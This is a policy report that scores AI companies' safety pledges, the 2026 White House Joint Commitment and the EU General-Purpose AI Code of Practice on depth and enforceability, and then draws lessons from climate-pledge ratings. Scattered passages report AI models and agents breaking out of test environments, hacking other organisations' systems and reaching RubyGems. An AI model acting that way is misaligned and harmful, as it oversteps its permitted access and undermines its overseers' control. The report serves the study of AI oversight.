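Across both documents, only paragraph VIII of the Seoul text mentions outsiders judging whether a company keeps its commitments. Companies must explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess "their adherence to that framework", meaning the company's own safety framework.

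The companies had a practical reason not to accept an outside judge in 2023 or 2024. The British and American governments' AI safety institutes were less than a year old at the time of the Seoul summit, and few other public bodies could have tested a frontier model. But the companies could have promised to accept a judge later.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new pledge at the White House. It is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier texts, did not sign this one. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the document has two pages, one of them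 for signatures.

The companies agreed to four "layers" of control:

- **Internal controls:** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
- **An internal team:** Staff check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
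- **An outside auditor:** The company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which also assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- **Board oversight:** An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the words about hacking. Mascellino noted that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

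All four promises score 2 for precision, because each company decides what counts as "robust" controls and how thorough the checks will be. Obligation is harder to score. Mascellino uses "should" when summarizing the four layers, but adds that the signatories committed to them whether or not they ever become law. The commitment supports a 3. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but that doesn't raise the score, because any firm public promise already puts a company's reputation at risk. Duball reported that nobody had announced a means of enforcing the agreement.

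The provision for an outside auditor scores 2 for delegation, higher than anything in the White House or Seoul texts. For the first time, the companies promised that someone else would assess whether they were doing part of what they had pledged. Trump seemed doubtful about outside inspection, telling reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", which he described as very complex.

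However, the auditor assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The standard is therefore the company's own intentions. Birch, the invented company that objects only to models that would probably kill a million people, might design its controls to detect only those models. If the controls did that reliably, an honest auditor would have to pass them. A stricter coder could give this provision a 1 because the auditor judges the controls and not the pledge.

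Board oversight scores 0. Independent directors may be more willing than managers to hear bad news, but they are still part of the company.

The Joint Commitment also covers less than the Seoul text. None of its four layers requires a company to set thresholds or to hold back a dangerous model.

### The government's task force

Trump signed the document, but his signature did not give the government authority to judge the pledge. He said that day that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

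In October, the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning suggests that the government may react if a company behaves badly. But the companies have not agreed to let the task force rule on whether they have kept the Joint Commitment. Without such an agreement, or a law giving it that authority, the task force's role in the pledge scores no more than 1.

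### What the December deadlines changed

The September document contained no dates. On December 3, 2026, the six companies agreed on deadlines with the task force, and the White House published them that evening. The deadlines below come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI. An arrow shows a change from the September wording.

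| Promise | Deadline | Precision | Obligation | Delegation | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | 2 → 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | 2 → 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | December 31, 2026 | 4 (new) | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
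| Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 1 | 0 | 1 |

The dates mainly raise precision. In September, a company with no auditor could say it was still looking for one, but from January 1 it will have missed a deadline. The auditor promise does not reach 4, because the companies have not defined how independent the auditor must be or how much it must examine. The roadmap promise does reach 4, like the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, although the roadmap itself could still be poor.

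Each company must have minimum standards by the end of January, but it can choose what they are, so the deadline achieves little. The companies also agreed in September to meet regularly to develop shared standards, so they may end up with similar ones, but the industry would then be writing the rules for its own pledge.

Obligation stays the same for most of the promises. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, reports that the White House statement uses a firm verb for the internal standards, which the signatories "committed to having in place". The September promise to have a board committee still stands, but the wording on the board meeting is weaker. The companies only "aim" to hold it by January 31, so a company that tried and failed to arrange one would have kept its word.

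News reports disagree about whether the deadlines bind anyone. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding" but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, and Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the whole accord "nonbinding". The firm promises stay at 3 for obligation because no contract or law backs them.

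The deadlines don't increase delegation, because they require companies to hire an auditor sooner but give the auditor no additional authority. They also don't set a date by which the auditor has to finish, so a company that signs a contract on December 31 will have met the deadline even if the first assessment takes two years.

### Who picks and pays the auditor?

The company probably both chooses and pays the auditor. It promises to "hire" one, and neither the four layers nor the deadlines include government approval of the choice or a shared fund to pay for it. The auditor reports to the committee of the company's board. The published terms don't require anyone to publish the findings or send them to the task force, so unless the auditor's contract grants more authority, the auditor can inspect the company but can't publish what it finds.

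An auditor hired by the company it audits has a conflict of interest, because it may lose the contract if it upsets the company. A company could also approach several auditors and choose the one that asks the fewest questions.

Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, and investors rely on the results, but those audits have safeguards that AI audits under the Joint Commitment lack. Public companies have to publish their financial auditor's opinion, their accounts have to follow rules that somebody else wrote, and regulators can punish an accountant who approves false accounts.

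If the task force chose the auditor, the company could not pick a lenient one. If the auditor had to publish its verdict, outsiders would know when a company had ignored an unfavorable one. Neither change would raise the delegation score above 2. A higher score would require the companies to agree in advance to accept the auditor's decision, or a law to make that decision binding, as European law does for some decisions of the EU's AI Office.

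### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the six companies had already given outsiders access before they agreed to the December deadlines. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. METR can publish its reports, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto publication. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

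Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access to information, but unlike a bank regulator, METR cannot order the company to change what it is doing.

METR's right to publish has already made a difference. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, writing that the company's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. A company that controlled what its evaluator published might have kept that disagreement private. But METR also reported, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. Even a short redaction, though, can remove the most important evidence. METR could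 still publish its conclusion, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication. A delay matters most when a finding concerns a model that OpenAI is about to release, because a report published after the release can no longer influence the decision to release it.

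The scope of an assessor's agreement matters as much as the right to publish, because an assessor that can write freely about one subject still cannot report on another that the agreement leaves out.

These arrangements could make some older promises easier to check. For example, an evaluator who can see a company's internal records could confirm that the company limited access to its weights. That would raise the promise's verifiability score for that company from 1 to 2. The delegation scores of the White House and Seoul texts stay the same because neither company has agreed to let an evaluator decide whether it kept those pledges.

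The arrangements may also mean that the December promise requires little or no further work from Anthropic and OpenAI. The September text allows for an "auditor or evaluator", so if METR's work covers Anthropic's safety controls, Anthropic may have met the promise about seven weeks before it agreed to a date. The same could be true of OpenAI. The Joint Commitment could still have contributed to Anthropic's arrangement, which Anthropic announced 16 days later. But an arrangement that gives six outsiders an employee's access usually takes longer than 16 days to negotiate, so Anthropic had probably started negotiating before it signed the commitment.

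### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles, published on December 4, 2026, give outsiders even less authority than the Joint Commitment. They came out of a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September, and confidential talks that the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, arranged afterward. The ten principles call for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). They also call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", as quoted by LaCasse, which is a general standard and would score 1 for precision.

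It isn't clear that the companies promised anything. LaCasse describes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists most of these companies only as having had participants among the contributors. It also quotes an OpenAI executive who says "we welcome" the principles, which doesn't commit OpenAI to following them.

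The foundation writes that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and it announced no body to assess what the companies do. Its director credited the king's "unique convening power" for the gathering, but the king has no authority to judge whether the companies keep to the principles.

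## Is the EU Code of Practice deeper than the voluntary pledges?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice probably demands more of companies than the White House or Seoul commitments, mainly because a law and a regulator back it. But signing is optional, and companies that sign still decide how much risk is acceptable.

The European Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to every company that provides a general-purpose AI model, one that can do a wide range of tasks. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and it covers many of the same topics as the Seoul text.

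### How the Code relates to the AI Act

A company that declines to sign the Code must still meet its duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code gives companies one way to show that they meet those duties.

| Article of the AI Act | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 51 and 52 | Criteria for which models pose "systemic risk", and a duty to notify the Commission of them |
| 53 | Duties for all providers of general-purpose models on documentation and copyright |
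| 55 | Duties for providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure |
| 56 | The legal basis for codes of practice |
| 91 to 93 | Powers to request information, evaluate models and require changes |
| 101 | Fines |

The Safety and Security chapter turns Article 55 into ten commitments with detailed measures. Companies that follow the Code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

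Following the Code does not entitle a company to a formal presumption that it is obeying the Act. Article 55 reserves that presumption for companies that meet harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the benefit of following the Code by calling this a "presumption of conformity".

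Signing may also bring less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include eight of the twenty Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

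xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. In its statement, which The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported, the company said that it supports AI safety. It objected to other parts of the Act and the Code as harmful to innovation, and to the copyright provisions as overreach.

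Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

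Meta's refusal to sign the Code is some evidence that it is deeper than the earlier pledges, because Meta had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. A company has little reason to turn down a text that places no burden on it. But Meta's objection covered all three chapters, so it doesn't show that the safety measures were the burdensome part.

### Four provisions compared with Seoul

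#### The safety framework

At Seoul, companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Under the Code, a company must complete its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. It must then give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days. It must also review the framework at least once a year and record how and why it made any change.

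The Code also requires companies to carry out what their frameworks describe, which the Seoul text does not.

However, the public may see less under the Code. It requires companies to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Mistral AI, which had not published a framework by June 2026, could therefore meet this part of the Code with a document that only the AI Office reads.

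#### Criteria for acceptable risk

The Seoul text lets companies define their thresholds almost however they like. The Code requires "systemic risk tiers" that are measurable and based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. These tiers are compulsory for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also add a safety margin and justify their criteria.

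Under the Code, Birch, the invented company that objects only to models that would probably kill a million people, could not use that threshold alone. It would also need a tier such as "the model can guide an untrained person through every step of making a pandemic pathogen", and would have to explain to the AI Office why any less capable model is safe enough. The AI Office might reject the explanation, but the Code sets no maximum probability or number of deaths, so Birch would still set those limits first.

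The Code also requires a company to wait if it doesn't know whether a model's risks are acceptable. Its signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, whereas a Seoul signatory stops if it finds that safeguards cannot keep the risk below its threshold.

Anthropic signed the Code and later dropped its own commitment to pause, but the Code's measure on proceeding has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. Anthropic could still argue that a risk is acceptable because rivals' models already pose it, but it would have to make that argument to a regulator.

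#### Independent external evaluation

Seoul signatories "should" consider the results of outside evaluations, while signatories to the Code "will ensure" that qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or one that was on the market before the Code. The second applies if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The company must justify either exception to the AI Office.

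The Code is also more specific about the conditions for testing. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. Evaluators can't depend financially on the company and, where appropriate, they should have access to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. After release, the company has to give outside evaluators free access for further research. It can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

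#### Serious incidents

The Seoul text has no provision on reporting incidents. Its closest passage advises that companies "should" share more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments.

The Code sets deadlines that run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
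| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company also has to report an incident if it thinks its model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm, even if it hasn't confirmed this. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

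#### The scores

One coder assigned the scores below. Effective cost compares each provision with what companies would probably have done without the pledge or the EU's rules.

| Provision | Text | Precision | Obligation | Delegation | Verifiability | Likely effective cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Seoul | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | About zero for the three early adopters, a new framework for others |
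| | Code | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Some for most companies, because of the reviews and the duty to follow the framework |
| Risk criteria | Seoul | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | Low, because companies choose the type and level of threshold |
| | Code | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Some for companies without measurable tiers |
| External evaluation | Seoul | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Close to zero |
| | Code | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | The price of extra tests, plus any delay to a release |
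| Incident reporting | Seoul | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Close to zero |
| | Code | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Low for the reports, possibly high if they lead to restrictions |

The Code doesn't score 4 for obligation because its measures are not themselves legal duties. A company that ignores one of them hasn't necessarily broken the law, but it has to show that it met its legal duty under Article 55 in another way. Article 55 itself would score 4 for obligation, but its duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is much vaguer than the Code's measures and would score only 1 for precision.

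Delegation scores 3 for a similar reason. The AI Office can make binding decisions about the Act, but not about every detail of the Code. A stricter or more generous coder could move either score by a point.

Incident reporting would score 4 for precision if it covered only deaths, but it also covers cyberattacks, for which the company first has to decide whether a breach was "serious".

### What the AI Office can do

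The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026, 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

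A later set of amendments, the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, until December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products until August 2, 2028. It did not delay enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.

The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it and order a company to reduce a risk. In extreme cases, the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said at a briefing in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

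The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than thirty providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. The questions for the most advanced developers were about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, all of which the Code also covers.

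OpenAI and Anthropic received requests for information after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Citing Euronews, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. The enforcement steps news outlets had reported by early December 2026 were requests for information, not fines or recalls.

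These cases raise the question of whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Some lawyers think its research exemption covers such tests, but the Commission told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no consensus, because the Act regulates products and relies on concepts such as placing them on the market.

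If the lawyers are right, the Code covers more than the AI Office can enforce. Signatories also promise to manage risks during development, but their promises about unreleased models would have no more legal force than the Seoul commitments.

Incident reporting has already failed at least once. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report that the Act required. The AI Office could not yet impose fines. The case therefore shows that a signatory can miss a fairly precise requirement when nobody can punish it, but not how companies will behave now that the office can fine them.

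### Does the Code change what companies do?

Part of the Code records what leading developers already did, such as writing frameworks with thresholds and matching safeguards. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, promoted the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). Downs and colleagues would see this as a warning, because parties that help write an agreement can keep out whatever they don't want to do.

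Other parts of the Code went beyond what companies had written down. Many of the frameworks in SaferAI's study got no credit for putting an executive in charge of risk or for looking for unfamiliar risks. The Code asks companies to assign responsibility for monitoring risk, and presumes they have done so properly if, among other things, they give the job to an executive who doesn't run research or products. It also requires open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. Some companies may already have done these things without describing them, so practice may have changed less than the documents suggest.

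The Code could probably change testing time more than anything else, because its example of 20 business days is far longer than some testers have had. But the testers told Axios about their short deadlines in July 2026, a year after the Code was published, which suggests that the Code had not yet made long outside tests normal. The short deadlines don't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and a company may use several groups of testers.

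Signing also didn't stop companies from weakening their public frameworks. xAI removed its proposed limits on hacking ability in August 2025, weeks after it agreed to sign a chapter that requires a measurable tier for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also weakened some of their promises. All three may have given the AI Office stricter documents than the ones they publish, but outsiders can't tell.

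The effective cost of signing also depends on whether the baseline includes the AI Act. Suppose that before the law existed, a company planned to spend $4 million a year on managing severe risks. Following the Code would cost it $10 million a year, and meeting Article 55 in its own way would cost $9 million. The law and the Code together add $6 million to its planned spending, but signing accounts for only $1 million of that. If the company's own way would have cost $12 million, signing would save it $2 million.

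Most of the additional depth therefore comes from the Act. The Code makes the Act's general duties more specific and gives the AI Office a standard to compare a company's conduct with.

### What changed between the drafts

The Code went through three public drafts, and the final version, planned for May 2, 2025, came out more than two months late (Jackson, 2025, *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). The drafters said the third draft refined the commitments while keeping the Code's objectives, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

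The list of systemic risks shrank from six in the first draft, published in November 2024, to the four compulsory risks in the final version. The first draft included large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. Discrimination is now one of many examples that a company considers when it looks for other risks, so the company can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind. Automated AI research is now listed as a possible source of loss of control.

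The number of safety commitments also fell, from sixteen in the third draft to ten. This is weak evidence about depth, because drafters can merge two commitments without removing anything a company has to do.

### Too weak or too heavy?

Many critics who find the EU's approach too weak worry more about enforcement than about the Code's wording. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the information requests necessary but not enough to enforce the Act. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the law, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

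Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a weakness in the power to withdraw a model, because a company can reply that it has fixed the problem or moved on to a different model. He would prefer that regulators specify which safeguards they will require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company solves the problem.

The Code also doesn't require companies to report a near miss on its own. Near misses matter as warnings, and the AI Office has less chance to prevent serious harm if companies report only after it happens.

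Even so, the EU's rules are unusually strong. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Only the EU legally required the companies that build models to evaluate them. The paper also reports analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcing such rules against frontier developers is politically fragile, since most of these companies are American and the US government opposes foreign limits on them.

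Meta's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act is partly right. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models, but it doesn't mention independent evaluators, forecasts of future capabilities or a healthy risk culture. The usual answer is that signing is voluntary, so the Code can include commitments that the law doesn't require.

That answer is weaker if the AI Office judges all companies by the Code, including those that didn't sign it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that the first information requests show that the office expects companies to have either signed or be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, Meta would still be held to the Code's standard despite not signing, and the Code would carry more weight than its voluntary status suggests.

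## What can the rating of climate pledges teach?

Climate researchers have spent years working out how much a pledge adds to what its signatory would have done anyway. Climate Action Tracker, a research project, has rated governments since 2009. At first it covered only their targets, according to its *Redefining climate action*, but it now also projects each country's emissions under its existing policies, which provides a rough baseline. Since 2022, the NewClimate Institute, a German research organisation, has examined how much companies' climate pledges commit them to. Parts of both methods would work for AI pledges.

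### How Climate Action Tracker rates a country

Türkiye, the host of the November 2026 UN climate summit, has made an ambitious-sounding promise to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 41% by 2030.

The raters first convert the target into an amount of emissions. Türkiye's 41% is a cut from a 2015 government forecast, not from past emissions. The forecast was that emissions would reach 1,175 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2030 under business as usual. (This unit converts other gases according to how much they warm the planet.) The raters then leave out forestry, because the carbon that forests absorb varies from year to year and a fire can release it again. Without forestry, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Türkiye*, the target allows 749 million tonnes, about 40% more than the country emitted in 2018.

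Next, they project emissions under current policies. For Türkiye they use two outside models, one from the Istanbul Policy Centre for the upper end of the range and one from the EU's Joint Research Centre for the lower end, and adjust both to match the latest reported emissions. The result is 587 to 627 million tonnes in 2030. The target is therefore at least 122 million tonnes above what Türkiye will probably emit under current policies, so it requires no additional effort.

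The last two figures are benchmarks for limiting warming to 1.5°C. One is Türkiye's part in the cheapest global way to meet that goal. The other is its fair share of the effort, given its responsibility for past emissions and its means.

| Türkiye in 2030 | Million tonnes | Compared with 2018 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 749 | About 40% above | Critically insufficient |
| Current policies | 587–627 | 10–18% above | Highly insufficient |
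| Cheapest global route to 1.5°C | About 365 | 31% below | Benchmark |
| Fair share | About 330 | 38% below | Benchmark |

The percentages for the benchmarks come from Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2026), an analysis of Türkiye's newest pledge under the Paris Agreement.

Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* has five categories, from "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible" down to "Critically insufficient". The lowest rating means that warming would exceed 4°C if every country followed the same approach. The raters rate a country's target against two benchmarks, average the two ratings, and then average the result with the rating for its policies. Türkiye's target is "Critically insufficient" against both benchmarks, and its policies are one category better. A country that falls between two categories gets the lower one, so Türkiye is "Critically insufficient" overall.

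These labels measure whether a country is doing enough, whereas depth depends on the gap between the first two rows of the table. A country that was already replacing its coal plants with cheap solar power could earn the top rating for a target that changed nothing. Türkiye's target does badly on both measures.

Even that gap can mislead. If a government passes a law to meet its target, the next projection of current policies will include the law, and the target will seem to require nothing. To measure depth, a rater needs a projection made before the pledge, or one that leaves out the policies the pledge caused.

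The same comparison works for the whole world. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments also meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. Where a target is weaker than current policies, the researchers use the policy projection instead, so a weak target like Türkiye's doesn't cancel out a real cut elsewhere. Meeting the targets would therefore lower projected warming by only about a tenth of a degree, although some current policies may exist because of earlier pledges.

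### How the NewClimate Institute rates a company

Companies tend to announce their climate pledges as slogans, such as "net zero by 2040". In *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025*, Hans, Smit and colleagues (2025) work out how large an emissions cut each slogan implies. They start with the company's total 2019 emissions, including those from its suppliers and from customers using its products. They then account for any emissions that the pledge leaves out or that the company plans to offset by paying for reductions elsewhere.

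Suppose a retailer, Hazel, emits 100 units a year: 10 from its own buildings and vehicles, and 90 from making and using the goods it sells. It pledges "net zero by 2030", but the pledge covers only the buildings and vehicles. Hazel plans to offset 4 of those 10 units, so the pledge commits it to cutting 6% of its total emissions.

Hans and colleagues compare the implied cut with what the company's industry would have to do to hold warming to 1.5°C. They also assess how fully the company discloses its emissions, whether it is making the main changes its industry needs, and what it does about the emissions that remain. They rate each company separately on transparency and on integrity, meaning the quality and credibility of its approach.

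Amazon has pledged to reach net-zero carbon by 2040. Hans and colleagues found no specific commitment to reduce emissions behind the pledge, so they could not calculate the cut it implied. The pledge also excludes products that Amazon sells from other brands. Amazon's emissions nearly doubled between 2019 and 2023.

None of the 20 companies in the 2025 edition had a strategy of "high" or even "reasonable" integrity. A few, including H&M, Stellantis and Apple, reached "moderate". According to Insurance Journal (2022), the first edition, in 2022, found that 25 large companies had together pledged to cut less than a fifth of the 2.7 billion tonnes they emitted in 2019.

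Hans and colleagues could not calculate a comparable figure for the 2025 edition. Across a wider group of 55 companies, they could not determine what 16 of the 2030 targets meant, and about another quarter depended on uncertain assumptions. The year before, they had calculated a median emissions cut of 30–33% between 2019 and 2030, compared with the 43% the world needs, but they gave up on a median in 2025. They blame incomplete disclosure and accounting methods that hide what a target means. For example, a technology company can buy certificates for renewable electricity and report lower emissions while the power stations that supply it emit as much as before.

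Raters also reach very different verdicts. The Science Based Targets initiative, which validates companies' targets, and the financial data company MSCI judged most of the big technology companies' targets to be in line with 1.5°C, or close to it. Hans and colleagues rated four of the five companies' 2030 targets "unclear" or "very poor", mainly because they did not accept the certificates.

The climate ratings share two weaknesses with the studies of AI companies. A poor rating, like a zero in Wang and colleagues' study, may mean only that a company published too little. Like SaferAI's scores, the ratings also do not estimate what a company would have done without its pledge.

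### Hot air

A target can look demanding because its starting point is too high. The best-known case comes from the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which industrialised countries accepted limits on their emissions for 2008 to 2012. Negotiators set most of the limits as a percentage of emissions in 1990. Carbon Market Watch (2013) pointed out that by 1997 emissions had already dropped significantly in Russia, Ukraine and most of the EU's Central and Eastern European members. The main reason was the economic collapse that followed the end of communism.

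Poland promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1988 level when they were already about 20% below it, according to *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?*, a Climate Action Network campaign newsletter. The target would have allowed emissions to rise by roughly a sixth.

Ukraine received allowances for 4.6 billion tonnes of emissions from 2008 to 2012 and used 43% of them, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine uses 43% of green house gas emission quota in 2008-2012*. It could have emitted more than twice as much and still kept its promise. Critics called surpluses like Ukraine's unused 2.6 billion tonnes "hot air" because they did not come from any effort to cut emissions. Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs* put the surplus for all countries at over 13 billion tonnes.

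Hot air can do more harm than a pledge that changes nothing. Countries could sell their spare allowances, which let the buyer emit more than its own limit, or save them for the next period. In 2012 governments restricted both selling and saving, and made it almost impossible for a country to build up a new surplus by choosing a weak target.

Türkiye's starting point is a forecast that nobody outside the government can check, whereas Kyoto's was an out-of-date measurement. Türkiye has pledged to emit 466 million tonnes less in 2035 than a forecast of 1,109 million tonnes, and that forecast is nearly double its 2024 emissions. The pledge doesn't explain how the government made the forecast, although Türkiye has promised details by the end of 2026. A second rater, the Center for Global Sustainability, calculated in its *2035 NDC Assessment* (2026) that the target would let emissions grow by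 31% from their 2023 level.

A baseline can be inflated without any intent to deceive. In 1997 nobody knew how quickly the former communist economies would recover, and a fast recovery would have used up much of their surplus emissions allowances. But a signatory gains from a high estimate, so someone else should estimate the baseline too.

AI pledges could have either fault. A company might promise to spend twice as much on safety tests as it did in 2022, when it had a tenth of its present staff. Or it might promise to block 90% of the dangerous answers its model would give "without safeguards", even though its safeguards already block 95%.

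### Four practices to copy

#### Publish the baseline

Climate Action Tracker gives its projection for each country as a range and names the sources for both ends. To do the same for an AI pledge, an outsider would have to turn each signatory's account of its practices and plans into a range.

Suppose a company called Elm pledges 20 days of outside testing for every major model. Its last three models got 6, 9 and 12 days. Without the pledge, the next model might have got 12 days again, or 15 if the trend had continued. The pledge therefore adds 5 to 8 days, and an honest rating would give that range.

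Elm has a reason to understate its plans, since a low baseline makes its pledge look deeper. A rater would need to check Elm's account against its past practice and the budgets it approved before negotiations began. The rater should also keep the original estimate on record, because later plans may already reflect the pledge. If the plans are too sensitive to publish, an auditor could hold them and release only the range.

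#### Rate the target and the delivery separately

Türkiye is on course to beat its climate target, but the target requires no action. A single score for keeping climate promises would make Türkiye look like a leader, so Climate Action Tracker rates targets and policies separately before combining them.

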